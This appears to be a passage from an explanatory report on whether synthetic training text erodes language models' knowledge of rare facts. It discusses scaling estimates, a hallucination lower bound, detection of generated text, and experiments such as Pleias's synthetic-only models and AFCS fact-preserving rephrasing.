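P is the model's size in billions of parameters, and S is the number of papers on the topic, a proxy for how often the training text covers it. The table shows the formula's predicted scores for climate change, the most common topic, and preventing school dropout in rural areas, one of the rarest.

| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million papers) | Rural school dropout (32 papers) |
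|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

Under the formula, a model must be about twice as large to score as well on a topic with a tenth as many papers. Model size explained 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency another 18%. Part of the effect of topic frequency may be unrelated to learning, since it is harder to name ten papers on a topic when only 32 exist.

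The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. But each score is based on only ten references, and across all 24 topics the model's scores had almost no correlation with topic frequency. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion.

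A fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. Thousands of pages may name a bridge without mentioning when it opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on facts they couldn't work out by reasoning. For subjects with Wikipedia articles in at least 16 languages, the models got 73% of names right but only 47% of founding or opening years. For subjects with articles in five languages or fewer, they got 30% of names and 26% of years right.

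*LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities in training text, reports that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns and forgets. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a base model, one that developers haven't yet tuned as an assistant, states falsehoods. The bound applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. In the simplest case, each of N training examples pairs a question about someone's birthday with either the correct date or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

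error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it rates as likely and those answers' share of the training distribution.

With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a model with δ = 0 states a falsehood at least 18.0% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some algorithm keeps the falsehood rate to about 20.1%, so the lower bound could not be much higher. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to 11.8 points and the lower bound drops to 7.7%.

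The model can memorise the birthdays that appear once, so they needn't cause the errors. By the Good–Turing estimate, a singleton rate of 20% means that about 20% of future questions will have a date as their answer but concern someone whose birthday isn't in the data. A calibrated model answers these with a date, because text like its training data would contain one, and the date is nearly always wrong.

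A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but its δ would be large. Tuning can push a model in that direction, so the bound doesn't apply to finished assistants. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) has an earlier version of the result that didn't include questions or "I don't know" answers.

Synthetic text makes the singleton rate misleading. If a generator rewrites every page five times, no fact appears only once, but a model trained on the result still has no information about people who weren't on the original pages. The rewritten examples aren't independent draws, so we can no longer estimate how much is missing by counting singletons.

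Rewriting can also lose more facts if developers discard the originals. Suppose facts that appear exactly twice make up 10% of the original examples. A similar Good–Turing estimate then implies that about 10% of future questions will be about facts that appear once in the originals. If the rewriting leaves out a quarter of those facts, the share of questions the model can't answer rises from about 20% to 22.5%.

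### How much training text is synthetic?

Training on synthetic text is common, but developers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to calculate its share of the data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias, names MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the developers whose recent models use synthetic rephrasing. It adds that many leading labs build their own synthetic datasets, none of which are public.

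Generated text also gets into training data by accident, through the web. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a February 2024 estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, that ChatGPT produces about a thousandth as many words each day as people do. That figure is old and includes private conversations, so it can't be converted into a share of the web. Myakala and colleagues advise developers to assume that any large web collection contains an unknown amount of generated text.

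Their tool, SynthSentry, tries to detect generated text in a collection before anyone trains on it. To the measures of word variety and rare word sequences described earlier, it adds how much three small language models disagree about the predictability of each document. Different models tend to agree more about generated text than about human text. The tool combines the three measurements into one distance from human writing:

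s = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

f is the list of measurements for the collection, μ is their average in known human text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary, separately and together. With a single measurement, s is the number of standard deviations from the human average. Using Σ avoids counting the same signal twice when two measurements overlap.

The tests were very small. On collections contaminated with crude, repetitive sentences, the combined score had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the amount of contamination, but word variety alone reached 0.97. With text from four small language models, a generated document scored higher than a human one 81% to 97% of the time, but Myakala and colleagues used only 12 documents of each kind.

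False alarms are a particular risk for specialised writing. A simple cut-off meant to flag 5% of clean documents flagged 21% of those in legal, clinical and encyclopaedic styles. Setting the cut-off with a separate, larger sample of clean text reduced this to about 4%.

In another experiment, Myakala and colleagues hid eight invented facts in a small collection that was 70% contaminated, removed the pieces with the highest scores, and fine-tuned a language model on the rest. The contamination did no clear harm, since the model recalled seven or eight of the facts when nothing was removed. Removing 75% of the collection also deleted two or three of the documents that stated the facts, and recall fell to five or six. Filtering out synthetic text to protect rare knowledge can therefore remove some of that knowledge.

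We also can't tell whether a page is worth keeping just from knowing that it is synthetic. A model may learn more from a generated page that correctly states a rare fact than from a human-written page that omits it.

### What models trained on synthetic text don't know

For the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft researchers trained 13-billion-parameter models without any ordinary web pages. Those trained only on synthetic data did worse on tests of knowledge and made up more false statements. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they scored far below an earlier model trained on both web pages and synthetic text.

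For *It's All Training*, Pleias trained a set of models entirely on synthetic text derived from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. One has 13 billion parameters and uses about a billion of them for each token. The researchers asked it about various subjects and checked each statement in its answers against Wikipedia. They also tested OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token.

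| Model and subjects | Declined to answer | Verifiable statements that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias model, subjects of its source articles | 20% | 82% |
| Pleias model, other Wikipedia subjects | 67% | 62% |
| OLMoE, the same other subjects | 7% | 81% |

The other subjects had articles that Wikipedia's editors rate as good, so many of them were probably not very obscure. But OLMoE had trained on about 100 times as much text, covering far more subjects. The difference therefore comes more from the narrow choice of source articles than from the use of machine-written training text.

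This is close to the cut-off that Dohmatob and colleagues analysed, where a model never learns the items its generator leaves out, however much more text the generator produces. Pleias chose the cut-off deliberately, and used only the opening summaries of about 40,000 of the articles. The company also wrote a fifth of the training questions to call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, which may be why the model mostly refuses when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

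The average results were good. Pleias trained three 600-million-parameter models of the same design, one on its synthetic data, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. The synthetic-data model led the other two by 16–17 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and by 11–14 on open-ended ones, even after the other two got extra training in how to answer. But the synthetic-data model lagged well behind a similar-sized model trained on web data on some tests of broad knowledge.

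Most synthetic rephrasing starts from a much wider range of pages. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts it preserves. They rewrote English Wikipedia with two existing methods, WRAP and Nemotron-CC, in which a language model receives a passage and selects what to include. The WRAP text contained 73% of the sampled facts and the Nemotron-CC text contained 77%. For pages with at least 100 facts, the shares were 61% and 67%. The missing facts often concerned minor people and places, single table rows, or exact dates that the rewriting had reduced to a year.

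Wang and colleagues' own method, AFCS, extracts individual facts and then generates text about each one. It kept 85% of the facts overall. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on another 20 billion tokens of each kind of text, then tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Monthly page views of the subject | Before | WRAP | Nemotron-CC | AFCS |
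|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 25.1 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 38.2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 20.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
| Over 10,000 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 51.1 | 49.9 |

All three kinds of synthetic text improved recall of less popular subjects, even though each left out facts. The gains came from extra training on material about Wikipedia subjects, so we can't tell from the first column whether the model learned more from the rewritten pages than it would have from the originals. Page views are a rough guide to difficulty, since the model did better on the least-viewed subjects than on those in the next group.

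The researchers then measured the effect of missing facts by training one model on questions about all the extracted facts and another on questions about half of them, with the same total amount of training. PopQA accuracy rose from 23.1% to 27.0% with all the facts, but only to 24.8% with half, so leaving out half the facts removed slightly more than half the gain. Keeping every fact but generating only one question about each gave 25.7%, so repeating facts across questions also helped.

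Replacing a small share of training data with well-chosen synthetic text can improve a model's recall. When Wang and colleagues replaced 5% of a 100-billion-token training mixture with AFCS text, PopQA accuracy rose from 23.2% to 26.1%. The average score on 12 general tests rose by 1.1 points, although scores on five of them fell.

These experiments change both how much of the text is synthetic and which facts it covers. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic text in models trained from scratch, but they measured perplexity over whole text collections. To isolate the effect on rare knowledge, researchers would have to vary the share in the same way and test each model on facts grouped by how often they appear in the original text.

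### Did recall fall as synthetic text spread?

The main argument against worrying about tail loss is that leading models kept improving through 2026 while their developers used synthetic data. This is strong evidence against general collapse. If only reasoning had improved, it would be weak evidence about rare facts, but Li measured obscure facts directly.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many are about entries in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, or the work of little-known computer scientists. Using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated that accuracy for models of the same size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. A total fall of more than about 1.3 points over these roughly 32 months is therefore unlikely.

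Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month for models of the same size. So developers found ways to make models reason much better without making them larger, but recall of obscure facts hardly changed.

Li also gives an example of models gaining rare knowledge. In May 2024, GPT-4o correctly described Hackergame as a hacking contest run by a Chinese university but made up the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones. By April 2026, several models could list challenges from more than one year.

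The test could still have missed a loss of rare facts. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing size, and dropped any that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the total, on the grounds that their answers were probably ambiguous. But the larger models were mostly newer too, so some of the dropped questions may have been about facts that newer models had lost.

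Larger training sets could also hide a loss of rare knowledge. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. If seeing more text improved recall while synthetic text reduced it, the two effects could roughly cancel out.

The choice of facts to test also matters. *It's All Training* describes Wikipedia and Wikidata as already integral to synthetic-data production, and AFCS starts from Wikipedia too. Facts from these sources are among the least likely to disappear, because developers generate extra text about them. They don't do this for a fact that appears only in a local newspaper or an old forum, and tests are less likely to include it.

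Languages and styles are a larger gap in the evidence. Smith and colleagues tested only English references, and Wang and colleagues used only English Wikipedia. About 20% of the Pleias data is in other languages, mainly a few European ones, but English source articles shaped that part too. None of these experiments measured whether models can still write in a rare dialect. Quality filters may also have made such dialects scarcer in the training data.

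Keeping older human text in the training data doesn't help with rare facts that people first write about now, when much more of the surrounding text may be synthetic.

### Size, refusals and search

A model's failure to give a rare fact isn't good evidence that synthetic text removed it, because the model's size is a simpler explanation in many cases. In Li's tests, each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use. A small model may therefore lack room for facts that its training data contained.

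Refusals can also look like lost knowledge. Scores fell from 73.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.6% for Opus 4.7 and 61.9% for Opus 4.8, but the later versions declined to answer more often, and a refusal earned no more credit than a wrong answer. The effect was clearer between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 72.6%, and Sonnet 4, which scored 51.1%. On one set of hard questions, the share of refusals rose from 15% to 85%. Sonnet 4 may still have stored many of those facts, but the test can't confirm it.

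A model may also have stored a fact but be unable to retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared the most popular fifth of facts with the least popular fifth. In leading models, the share of facts stored differed by only about 5 percentage points, but the gap in direct recall was far larger. The storage gap was much larger in smaller models.

Reasoning before answering can help models retrieve facts. In Li's tests, it raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on the second-hardest level from 16.5% to 46.4%. But the average gain over 30 pairs of models was only 2.3 points, and there was no benefit on the hardest level. If leading models have stored most rare facts but struggle to retrieve them, training them to recall facts better would help more than removing synthetic text from their data.

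Search tools can supply facts that a model never learned, and Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for topics too rare to learn reliably. But search works only if some page still states the fact and the tool can find it among the pages that don't. Search is also less useful for a rare dialect or style, because the model must write in that dialect or style rather than look up an answer.
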